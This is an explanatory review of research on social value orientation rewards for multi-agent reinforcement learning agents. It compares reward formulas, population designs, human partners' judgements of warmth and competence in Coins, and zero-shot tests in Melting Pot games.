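The formula also divides by the agent's own reward, which is often zero. If the others have a positive reward, a programmer can reasonably set the angle to 90°, as in the table above. If everyone has zero, as at the start of every episode, the angle is undefined and the programmer has to choose one. The angle also jumps when the agent's own reward crosses zero. If an altruist's smoothed reward falls from just above zero to just below it while the others' average is positive, its reward angle changes from 90° to −90° and its penalty rises from 0 to 0.63 per step.

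Demir and colleagues found a further fault when agents differ in what they can earn. A low earner can get closer to equality by removing a high earner from play, which helps no one. In their version of Harvest, an apple was worth 0.5 points to five of the agents and 1.5 to the other five, and all ten had a target of 45°. A hit from the beam removed an agent from play for 25 steps. Both types fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of play, so the researchers conclude that the low earners were aiming at them.

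To fix this, they rescale each agent's smoothed reward by its own lowest and highest values so far, which also keeps the angle from going negative. Together with agent-specific weights and local reward estimates, this closed the gap in time out of play. Later work on agents that play with people replaced the penalty with the weighted sum, which is simpler.

### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues mainly asked whether a population does better when its agents have different angles. They trained populations of 30 agents with angles between 0° and 90°, drawing groups of five at random for each episode, so each agent met many combinations of co-players.

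In each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing each agent's angle from a bell curve. They used five means, from 15° to 75°, and four standard deviations, from 5.6° to 11.3°, with four populations for each combination.

They chose w by training smaller populations of altruists and keeping the value with the highest collective return, which was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. They used these values at every angle, so any bias from the tuning would favour the uniform altruists.

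The table shows the average results after training. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so 1 means all agents earned the same and 0 means one agent earned everything.

| Population | Mean angle | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
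| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, the uniform prosocial populations had the highest equality, which is what the formula rewards, but they earned only 13% more than the selfish ones. In Cleanup, no population with a mean of 45° or less produced a meaningful number of apples, so the equality scores for those populations are not very informative.

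The uniform altruists earned the most reward in HarvestPatch but shared it least equally. In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much reward as the uniform altruists and shared it far more equally.

A population can have a high total return even if some agents get nothing, so McKee and colleagues also compared median returns, the amount the middle agent in a population earns. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. Both differences were statistically significant. These medians are consistent with the collective returns only if the collective returns are totals for all 30 agents, which would mean about 20 apples per agent in the selfish HarvestPatch populations.

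### Why altruists split into eaters and non-eaters

An altruist reaches its target when it gets no reward and its co-players get some. Five altruists cannot all do this, because at least one of them has to eat the apples. McKee and colleagues report that most agents in these populations did the work that supports the group, which satisfied their preference, while a few specialised in eating, which went against theirs. The researchers compare this to the lazy agent problem, in which an agent that shares in a group's reward stops learning its own part of the task.

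The shape of the penalty probably contributes. An altruist's first apple leads to about 7.3 points of later penalties, as calculated above. An altruist that already eats one apple every four steps has a smoothed reward of about 10, while its co-players still average 1. One more apple only moves its reward angle from 5.7° to 5.2° and adds about 0.08 points of penalties. Either altruist gains 1 point from eating the apple, so learning by small adjustments pushes an altruist that rarely eats towards eating nothing, and one that eats a lot towards eating more.

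The agents in a group can all meet the same target at once only if it is 45°, when they all get the same reward. In a mixed population, agents with lower target angles have more to gain from eating and those with higher ones have more to gain from helping, so the group doesn't depend on some altruists acting against their preference.

The split also appears without the target-angle penalty. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five in Cleanup, adding a multiple of the others' average smoothed reward to each agent's own reward, which is close to the weighted-sum form. The agents produced 1,530 apples per episode, the most of any design in the study. The richest agent took a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. A linear reward has no term that would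 prevent such inequality.

### Behaviour at different angles

To see how individual agents behaved, McKee and colleagues took one well-performing mixed population from each game and recorded 100 episodes. Both populations had a mean target angle of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. Agents with higher target angles experienced higher reward angles, so the penalty influenced how the group divided its reward. But the reward angles were generally below the targets, so the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets called for.

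In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch uneaten, and they kept further from other agents. Distance helps because several agents in the same patch can use it up quickly, whereas a single agent can harvest it indefinitely.

In Cleanup, agents with higher angles removed more pollution and left for the river while more apples were still in view, whereas agents with lower angles tended to wait until the shortage had already begun. All of these relationships were statistically significant, but they come from a single population per game, with most of the angles between about 60° and 90°, so they cannot show how a selfish or moderately prosocial agent would behave in the same population.

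### Did diversity make the difference?

McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations learn better and more general policies than uniform ones, but their comparison varies both the mix of agents and the mean angle. The mixed populations had means of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°, while the uniform ones had angles of 0°, 45° and 90°. The uniform median therefore covers 0° and 45°, where nobody cooperates in Cleanup, and 90°, where altruists split into eaters and non-eaters. The mixed median includes 60° and 75°, which no uniform population had.

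The two designs overlap only at 45°, where diversity made little difference. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations earned 764 and the uniform ones 666, a gap of about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. Equality was 0.95 in the mixed populations and 0.97 in the uniform ones. In Cleanup, both kinds of population failed, with returns of 6 for the mixed and 1 for the uniform.

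Raising the mean angle from 60° to 75°, however, increased the Cleanup return among the mixed populations from 319 to 1,939. The best mean is close to 76.0°, the angle at which a weighted-sum agent in a group of five maximises total reward, but the penalty uses a different formula, so the two angles need not agree.

The best evidence that diversity itself helps comes from comparing mixed populations with different spreads of angles. In HarvestPatch, populations with a wider spread had a slightly higher median return when the mean angle was high (p = 0.03). In Cleanup, there was no significant effect of this kind (p = 0.30). The widest spread was only 11.3°, so the study did not test more varied groups, such as those combining selfish agents with altruists.

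Uniform populations at 60° and 75° would have settled much of this. Guo and colleagues trained agents that all had a target of 67.5°, and these earned 1,060 in Cleanup, so a population evidently doesn't need mixed angles to get the river cleaned. But they used seven agents, a different map and a different learning algorithm, and they did not report how equally the agents shared the apples. Diversity may still have kept equality high in McKee and colleagues' 75° populations. Any population might also have shared well at that angle, because an agent with a target of 75° is supposed to get about a quarter as much as its co-players, rather than nothing.

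### Penalising inequality directly

Researchers had a way to discourage unequal outcomes before they had SVO agents. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike both having less than others and having more, and Hughes and colleagues turned this idea, called inequity aversion, into a reward for learning agents. For an agent in a group of n,

shaped reward = own reward − α/(n − 1) × (total amount by which others are ahead of it) − β/(n − 1) × (total amount by which it is ahead of others)

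The formula compares smoothed rewards and adds up the gaps over all co-players. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind, which the researchers loosely call envy, and β sets the penalty for being ahead, which they call guilt. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Unlike the penalty based on reward angle, this one grows with the size of the gap between rewards. If an agent's smoothed reward is 3 and each co-player's is 1, β = 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.1. With rewards of 30 and 10, the penalty is 1. A 45° agent with w = 0.2 would get a penalty of 0.09 in both cases. Neither design imposes a penalty when every agent's reward is zero.

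Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents and found that guilt and envy helped in different games. Guilt helped in Cleanup because an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. In the resulting groups, two agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy did not help there because fining an agent that stays in the orchard does not make cleaning more attractive.

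In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five made the group's harvest sustainable by fining the agents that took too much. Enforcing cooperation this way was very wasteful, because each fine destroyed as much reward as 51 apples provide. Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse agents did much worse in a seven-agent Harvest game, with an average collective return of −1,935, because they either fined one another or almost stopped harvesting.

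When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, guilt stopped helping in Cleanup and envy stopped helping in Harvest. They argue that inequity aversion works as an early warning because inequality appears at once, while the damage from overharvesting comes much later and is hard for an agent to connect with its cause. They also acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, so nearly the whole group has to be guilty for cooperation to last, and that the agents react to what others have already earned instead of what they are about to earn.

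### Combining altruism with fairness

A preference for equality gives agents no reason to produce more, and a preference for the others' total gives them no reason to share. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper with a 2022 conference header that went online in July 2026, put both into one formula. For two agents with positive returns,

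shaped return = (α × own return^ρ + (1 − α) × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight an agent puts on itself, and ρ controls its concern for equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, with no concern for equality (the paper gives ρ = 0 for this case, which doesn't match its equation). Lower values of ρ make unequal outcomes worth less. As ρ approaches 0, the formula ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of logarithms, as Xu and colleagues do.

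Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3, which corresponds to an SVO angle of 66.8° at ρ = 1. Suppose an agent with this α can either leave all 10 apples to the other agent or split them 5 and 5. At ρ = 1, leaving them all is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and splitting them is worth 5, so the agent leaves them all. At ρ = 0.2, leaving them all is worth 0.7⁵ × 10 ≈ 1.7 and splitting them is still worth 5, so the agent prefers to split them.

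The formula uses future returns, which the training system can calculate once an episode is over, so an agent that cleans now gets credit for the apples both agents eat later. When some returns are negative, the system applies the formula to gains and losses separately and subtracts the result for losses from the result for gains.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, so that one cleaner had trouble keeping up. They ran each method ten times and counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode.

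| Agents learn from | Reward per step | Equality of reward | Equality of cleaning | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness (α = 0.3, ρ = 0.2) | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
| The group's average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |

Agents that learned from the group's average reward cleaned almost as much in total as those with the combined formula, but one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. Sharing the work produced 72% more reward. The unreliable beam made a second cleaner especially valuable, and with a normal beam both agents cleaned in only six of the ten runs.

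Further runs tested the effects of altruism and fairness separately. Lowering α, which makes agents more altruistic, increased the amount of river cleaning, but at very low values both reward and work became much less equal. Lowering ρ, the fairness parameter, left the amount of cleaning about the same and divided both the work and the apples more evenly.

In Harvest, a pair of agents with α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6 earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents that learned from the average reward and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones. Fairness contributed little, since agents in Harvest tend to share equally anyway. With five agents, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even at −10 the agents partly overharvested. The comparison between methods in Harvest used only one random seed, and Wei and colleagues did not test their formula against the target-angle penalty in either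 game.

Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that fairness can also raise output in larger groups. They trained seven agents in Cleanup to maximise either the sum of the agents' returns or the sum of the logarithms of those returns. With the plain sum, the group levelled off at about 40 apples per episode, nearly all eaten by two agents, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8. The group trained on the logarithms reached about 120 apples, with all seven agents eating similar amounts. Of the weights on others tested in the logarithmic version, 0.7 did best and full altruism did worst. Episodes lasted only 100 steps and training was short, so the agents that maximised the plain sum might have caught up with more training.

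Mohamed and colleagues found that inequity aversion can produce a similar result if agents take the future into account. In their Cleanup experiments, an agent that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though new apples were about to grow for the cleaner, so agents stopped eating when the penalty for being ahead was strong. Mohamed and colleagues then had each agent use its own experience to estimate its co-players' rewards, and add an estimate of what those co-players would later earn from their current positions.

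With this change, each of the five agents took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The group produced around 1,350 apples, 12% fewer than the group of altruists whose poorest member earned nothing. But every agent in these runs could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted the agents to a window of 15 by 15 squares, the size McKee and colleagues had used, cooperation collapsed. The agents now estimated future reward from views of different parts of the map, and they reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

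## Prosocial and selfish agents judged by human partners

Researchers usually judge agents trained with different SVO angles by collective return. When the co-player is a person, it also matters whether that person wants to keep playing with the agent. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested this in three studies with 501 people in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. They trained their agents with the weighted-sum form instead of the target-angle penalty.

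### From a penalty to a projection

In an appendix, they describe SVO at three levels. At the most general level, it widens an agent's self-interest to include the interests of a group. Below that, an angle represents how reward is divided between the agent and the others. The third is the formula that turns the angle into a reward, the only level they change. They note that the new formula parallels Griesinger and Livingston's model of human preferences but do not explain why they replaced the penalty.

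They call the new formula a vector projection. The agent's own reward and the others' average reward mark a point, and the shaped reward is how far that point lies along the direction of the agent's angle θ, just as on the psychologists' ring. If an arrow from the origin to the point has length L and points at the reward angle φ, the weighted sum becomes

shaped reward = L × cos(φ − θ)

If an agent gains 1 point and its only co-player loses 2, the arrow is √5 ≈ 2.24 long and points at −63.4°. For an agent at 45°, the gap between the two angles is 108.4°, so the shaped reward is 2.24 × cos(108.4°) ≈ −0.71. Any gap wider than 90° makes the shaped reward negative.

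Both forms therefore depend on the gap between the agent's angle and the reward angle. For a given gap, the penalty subtracts the same amount regardless of the size of the rewards, while the projection multiplies the cosine of the gap by that size. The table compares the two forms on a single step for an agent at 45° with one co-player, using a penalty weight w of 0.2.

| Own reward | Co-player's reward | Weighted sum | Own reward minus penalty |
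|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.66 | 1.91 |
| 20 | 20 | 28.3 | 20.00 |
| 20 | 60 | 56.6 | 19.91 |

The two forms rank the first two allocations in opposite orders. When the co-player gets 6 instead of 2, the weighted sum doubles, but the agent does slightly worse under the penalty because the split is now unequal, even though neither player gets less. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the difference between the weighted sums ten times larger but leaves the difference between the penalties at 0.09.

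The weighted sum needs only the angle, whereas the penalty also needs a weight w, which McKee et al. (2020) had to tune for each game.

McKee, Bai and Fiske still describe the angle as a target for how reward is divided, but with the new formula this is accurate only when the available splits lie on a circle. An agent at 30° that can divide ten apples freely maximizes its weighted sum by taking all ten, whereas the penalty would be smallest if it kept 6.3 and left 3.7.

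### What the angle does in Coins

Two players of different colours move around a small room in which coins of either colour appear at random. As in the *SocialJax* version, a player gets 1 point for any coin, and the other player loses 2 points if the coin was theirs. The group does best if each player collects only coins of their own colour. The weighted-sum form gives these shaped rewards for the two kinds of coin:

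| Role | Agent takes a coin of its own colour | Agent takes a coin of the co-player's colour |
|---|---|---|
| Individualistic (0°) | 1 | 1 |
| Prosocial (45°) | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Altruistic (90°) | 0 | −2 |
| Competitive (−45°) | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Sadistic (−90°) | 0 | 2 |

An individualist agent has no reason to distinguish between the coin colours, while a prosocial agent loses as much from taking the wrong coin as it gains from taking the right one. With the target-angle penalty and w = 0.2, a prosocial agent would still receive a reward of 0.62 on the step when it took the wrong coin, and only the smoothed penalties on later steps could deter it.

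McKee, Bai and Fiske trained selfish agents (0°) and prosocial agents (45°), each playing against copies of itself for 50 million steps. The selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave the other player's coins alone. Their collective return stayed around zero, because a coin adds 1 point to the group's total when the matching player takes it and subtracts 1 when the other player does, so taking both colours equally often produces no net gain. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid the other player's coins, and their collective return rose markedly.

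To vary the agents' skill as well, the researchers added a "trembling hand". Half of the time, it replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one. The random action can match the chosen one because there are only five actions (standing still and moving in four directions), so the agent still takes its chosen action on about 60% of steps. The trembling hand was used in testing and in play with people, but not in training. Using each of the two angles with and without it gave four agents.

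### Three studies with human partners

All participants lived in the United States and signed up through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They used the keyboard to move and earned a bonus for each point. About 18 coins appeared in each one-minute episode, so people judged an agent on a small number of visible choices.

In Study 1, 101 people each played 12 episodes, meeting every agent three times. After each episode, they rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" their co-player was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average of the first two ratings measured warmth, which in social psychology concerns whether someone's goals fit with one's own. The average of the other two measured competence, or how well someone achieves their goals. After every second episode, participants also said which of the last two agents they preferred.

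People react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so Study 2 repeated this with 99 new participants and no negative payoffs. Whenever anyone took a coin, both players got 2 points more than before. The player who took the coin now got 3 points, whatever its colour. The other player got 2 points, or none if the coin was their own colour.

Study 3 kept these payoffs but had participants make a choice instead of stating a preference. Each of the 301 participants played one episode with one randomly assigned agent, rated it, and then decided whether to play another episode with the same agent or alone.

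| Average rating (1 to 5) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth of agents at 0° | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Warmth of agents at 45° | 3.52 | 3.48 | 3.14 |
| Competence of erring agents | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Competence of steady agents | 3.53 | 3.49 | 3.75 |

The angle had a large effect on perceived warmth in all three studies, including the last, in which each person saw only one agent for one minute. Errors had a smaller effect on perceived competence, which they lowered. In the first two studies, participants also rated the selfish agents as somewhat more competent than the prosocial ones, and the erring agents as slightly warmer than the steady ones. The erring agents probably seemed warmer because errors made the selfish ones worse at taking other people's coins.

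The change of payoffs in Study 2 suggests that people were not reacting only to losing points. Suppose a selfish agent takes four coins of each colour and a prosocial agent takes only four of its own. Under the original payoffs, the participant loses 8 points to the selfish agent and none to the prosocial one. Under the new payoffs, the participant gains 8 points from either. The selfish agent still does harm, because the participant could have collected the four coins of their own colour, but it no longer takes points away. Even so, the difference in warmth between the two angles fell only from 1.77 to 1.69.

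### Warmth, score and competence

Participants preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones in all three studies. Since the experimenters controlled which agents people met, this is good evidence that the angle affects preferences. The effect could still come only from points, because people tend to score higher with a prosocial partner. McKee, Bai and Fiske therefore compared how well three kinds of information predicted the preferences. The table gives the fit of each prediction, from 0 (explains nothing) to 1 (explains everything). Study 3 used a different measure of fit, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

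| Prediction based on | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Which agents the participant met | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Warmth accounted for most of the advantage. In Study 3, each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds that a participant would play with the agent again by 2.10, which would raise a 50% chance to about 68%. Warmth still predicted which agents participants preferred when score was held constant. An increase of one standard deviation in warmth multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 3.02 in Study 1, 5.56 in Study 2 and 2.27 in Study 3. For score, the corresponding figures were 2.13, 1.50 and 1.47.

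This comparison is somewhat biased against score. The screen showed the last three coins collected but no running total, so participants knew only roughly how many points they had. They also rated an agent's warmth shortly before stating their preference, and may have rated an agent as warm because they already liked it. The size of the advantage over score is therefore less certain than the finding that people notice an agent's orientation and care about it.

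The researchers expected people to prefer competent agents as well, but participants' stated preferences in the first two studies showed the opposite. When a participant rated one agent a point more competent than another, the odds of preferring it were multiplied by 0.78 in Study 1 and 0.81 in Study 2. In Study 3, perceived competence had no significant relationship with participants' actual choice to play again (p = 0.88).

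The payoffs can explain at most part of this preference. Under the original rules, a co-player can never add to a participant's score. The participant loses nothing when the co-player takes its own coins and loses 2 points when it takes the participant's, so the best possible partner is one that stands still. But in Study 2 a skilled prosocial agent earned the participant 2 points with every coin, and the preference hardly changed. In the journal version of the paper (2024), McKee, Bai and Fiske suggest that their instructions may have made the game seem like a contest, so that participants mistook selfishness for competence.

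The finding does not hold for every kind of AI partner. *LearnLM* (2024), which tested AI tutors, found that both warmth and competence made learners more willing to use a tutor again. Unlike a tutor, whose skill directly serves the learner, an agent in Coins can use its skill against the other player. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) studied a decision-making task that people performed alongside an AI partner, and found that the partner's actual performance did not significantly affect preferences. Participants disliked partners that intruded on the parts of the task that participants had kept for themselves. A selfish agent does something similar when it takes a coin of the participant's colour.

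### Orientations that people did not meet

McKee, Bai and Fiske tested only two angles in one game, so their results provide little evidence about the rest of the ring. The shaped rewards in Coins suggest how agents in other roles would play. An altruist at 90° gains nothing from its own coins and would have no reason to collect any. A competitor at −45° gets three times as much from a participant's coin as from its own, so it would seek out the participant's coins, whereas an individualist takes whichever coin is nearest.

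It is unclear whether people could tell a selfish agent from a competitive one. Participants described the selfish agents as hostile and taunting, and one reported feeling "anger and hatred" towards one of them. Yet a selfish agent, at 0°, puts no weight on its co-player's losses. Participants evidently mistook indifference for malice, at least over a few one-minute episodes, and a competitive agent might not have seemed much worse.

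The prosocial agents made some participants feel guilty. One called their co-player "too nice" and tried not to take many points from it, while another admitted to stealing coins because it was easy. So people who like an agent will not necessarily treat it well, and an agent that always cooperates may encourage people to take advantage of it.

A later experiment, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, gives some support to this worry. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. When they knew their partners were language-model agents, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as people did with each other. They cooperated significantly less with selfish agents and with agents that nearly always cooperated. These agents did not learn from an SVO reward, but the result suggests that a higher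 SVO angle does not necessarily make people cooperate more, even if it makes an agent seem warmer.

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) comes closer to the Coins studies, because its agents were trained to negotiate with either a selfish or a fair reward. People liked the fair agents more and were more satisfied with the outcome, partly because they got more points from them. However, they rated an agent trained with a selfish reward against selfish partners almost as highly as the fair agents. People see only an agent's behaviour, which depends on its training partners as well as its reward.

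Warmth also seems to affect whether people will take a risk on an agent. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026) had 400 people in the United States play a trust game, in which a player gains by handing over money only if the other player returns enough of it. Participants trusted AI partners less than human ones, and the difference was especially large when the partner was low in warmth. The researchers manipulated warmth directly, which avoids the problem that people may call an agent warm because they already like it.

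Researchers have also used the angle to describe how people behave from moment to moment. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle, both trying to cross the same intersection. Players earned a bonus for passing first and lost points for changing speed, and a collision brought both a heavy penalty. The researchers calculated both players' SVO angles throughout each encounter and added them together. In the best encounters, the sum quickly settled near 90°, with one player going first and the other giving way. The sum stayed below 90° when the players collided and rose above it when both held back.

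As in Chicken, the players have to settle who gives way. The sum of their angles does not fully capture this, since two players at 45° also add up to 90° without settling who goes first. Yang and colleagues combined the angle with two other principles: the outcome should be predictable early, and the player with the advantage should go first. They built all three into language-model agents, then trained smaller, faster models to imitate them. In live play with people, the resulting agent earned a total score nearly four times that of the baseline strategy and 43% higher than that of pairs of people. Because the agent was built on all three principles together, the gain can't be credited to the angle alone.

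## Populations that mix competitive, selfish and prosocial agents

The agents that people played with in Coins had trained only with copies of themselves. Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with different SVO angles together, including a negative one, and then used the group as training partners for a new agent. To test whether training with varied partners prepares an agent for unfamiliar ones, they used zero-shot evaluation, in which an agent plays with co-players it never encountered in training and does no further learning.

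The agents in the group learned from the weighted-sum reward. In the two-player games, their angles were −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. An agent at −15° puts a weight of 0.97 on its own reward and −0.26 on its co-player's, so it gives up a point only if the co-player loses more than 3.7 points as a result. It is much less competitive than an agent at −45°, which gives up a point whenever that makes its co-player lose more than one.

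### Matrix games on a map

The two-player games use the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt payoffs given earlier. Players walk around a small map and gather green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. Each player starts with one of each. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive rewards as if each had cooperated with a probability equal to the share of green resources in its inventory.

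Suppose one player has gathered four green resources and the other four red ones. The first then cooperates with probability 5/6 and the second with probability 1/6. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first gets 0.69 points on average and the second 4.03. If the first always cooperated and the second always defected, they would get 0 and 5. A player that gathers more before interacting gets closer to a pure choice, but gathering takes time.

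After each interaction, both players' inventories reset and play continues. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes these games and their tests, and gives the expected number of interactions per episode for trained agents as more than 50. A player can't see its co-player's inventory, but it can watch which resources disappear and remember how earlier interactions went. It could therefore learn a conditional strategy such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last choice.

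### What each angle asks for

The earlier thresholds show what each agent should do if it treats an interaction as a one-shot game. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, the better choice can depend on how likely the co-player is to cooperate, so the table gives the probability at which the better choice changes.

| SVO angle | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken: swerve if the chance that the other swerves is | Stag Hunt: go for the stag if the chance that the other does is |
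|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | Always defect | below 23% | above 68% |
| 0° | Always defect | below 50% | above 50% |
| 60° | Always cooperate | below 98% | above 18% |
| 75° | Always cooperate | anything | above 11% |

In all three games, an agent at −15° has the same best reply to a known choice as a selfish agent. When it doesn't know what the other will do, it is more willing than a selfish agent to go straight in Chicken and less willing to risk hunting the stag. Going straight becomes dominant in Chicken only below −21.8°, and hunting alone becomes dominant in Stag Hunt only below −26.6°. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a negative angle makes no difference, because a selfish agent already defects whatever the other does. Agents at the four angles therefore need only two behaviours in that game.

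### What the agents gathered

During training, each agent spent half of its episodes with copies of itself and half with other members of the group, because the Melting Pot tests can put several copies of an agent in one game. Madhushani and colleagues trained three such groups for each game. For comparison, they trained groups of selfish agents in the same way, using only the extrinsic reward. An agent at 0° has the same reward as these selfish agents, so any difference in its behaviour comes from its training partners.

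To compare policies, the researchers averaged the agents' inventories over 500 interactions. In each game, the selfish agents all gathered red and green in similar proportions. The agents with different angles gathered clearly different proportions, and those with higher angles gathered a larger share of green.

This measure shows how much an agent cooperates on average, but not whether it cooperates more with partners that have cooperated before. An agent that cooperates half the time at random and one that plays tit-for-tat against such a partner could have the same average inventory.

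Language models given different orientations also behave differently when they play together. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) put players with orientations of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60° into one group in Port of Mars, a game in which players pursue their own points but must also invest in the health of a shared system. The player at −15° averaged 10 points and the one at 60° averaged 4. Players with low angles rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered.

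### Red, green, blue and orange mushrooms

Externality Mushrooms has five players, so Madhushani and colleagues added an agent at 90°. The mushrooms differ in who benefits when a player eats one. A red mushroom gives the eater 1 point. A green one gives 2 points, shared equally by all five players, and a blue one gives 3 points, shared by the other four. An orange one costs the eater 0.1 points and destroys each red mushroom with 25% probability.

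The table applies the weighted-sum form to these immediate rewards.

| Mushroom | Eater gets | Each co-player gets | −15° | 0° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Orange | −0.1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0 |

By this calculation, red is best for the two agents with low angles and blue is best for the other three. Two further rules complicate the choice. A player that eats a green or blue mushroom can't move while it digests, and blue takes longer. Green mushrooms grow back only after someone eats a green or blue one, and blue mushrooms only after someone eats a blue one. If everyone eats red, the mushrooms eventually run out.

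The researchers measured what fraction of each agent's diet came from each kind of mushroom. The selfish agents again had similar diets. In the mixed group, agents with high angles ate more green and blue mushrooms, while those with low or negative angles ate red ones and even some orange ones.

The reward at −15° gives an agent little incentive to eat orange mushrooms, although doing so looks like spite. The agent gains 0.06 by destroying a red mushroom that a co-player would have eaten, because this lowers the others' average reward by a quarter of a point, but it loses 0.97 by destroying one that it would have eaten itself. When all five players are equally likely to eat a given red mushroom, the agent loses 0.14 on average by destroying it, plus 0.10 for eating the orange one. An agent at 0° gains nothing from others' losses. The agents may have had an indirect reason to eat orange mushrooms,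 since fewer red mushrooms could push co-players towards green ones, which benefit everyone. They may also not have learned to avoid the orange ones.

Even a selfish agent earns more reward in the long run from green mushrooms than from red ones, so eating red mushrooms is not a clear sign of selfishness. In Willis and colleagues' experiments, agents that trained in the full group from the start did not learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents learned it when the researchers began with one player and added the others gradually.

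Whether sharing reward helps depends on the version of the game. It did not help Willis and colleagues' agents, but in Guo and colleagues' own version, full sharing raised the return from 232 to 398.

### A selfish learner with mixed partners

Madhushani and colleagues then froze the policies of the mixed group and trained a new agent to play with them. This learner maximised only its own extrinsic reward. They trained a similar learner with the frozen selfish agents. They trained two more learners with fictitious co-play, which adds versions of each partner saved at the start and around the middle of that partner's training, so that the learner also meets unskilled partners.

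The tests came from Melting Pot, with ten scenarios for each two-player game and four for Externality Mushrooms. In each scenario, the researchers rescaled the agents' returns so that the best agent scored 1 and the worst 0, then averaged over scenarios. The comparison included an agent acting at random and "exploiters" trained directly on the test scenarios.

| Agent tested | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Externality Mushrooms |
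|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner trained with mixed angles | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 |
| Mixed angles, plus earlier versions | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
| Learner trained with selfish agents | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.612 |
| Selfish agents, plus earlier versions | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| Selfish agent without a second stage | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.660 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
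| Exploiter | 0.988 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

Excluding the exploiters, training with mixed angles gave the best result only in Stag Hunt, where it beat the learner trained with selfish agents by 0.020. With three training runs and no margins of error, that difference could be chance. Averaged over the four games, the two learners trained with mixed angles scored 0.73 and 0.74, the two trained with selfish agents scored 0.75 and 0.80, and the selfish agents that had no second stage scored 0.75.

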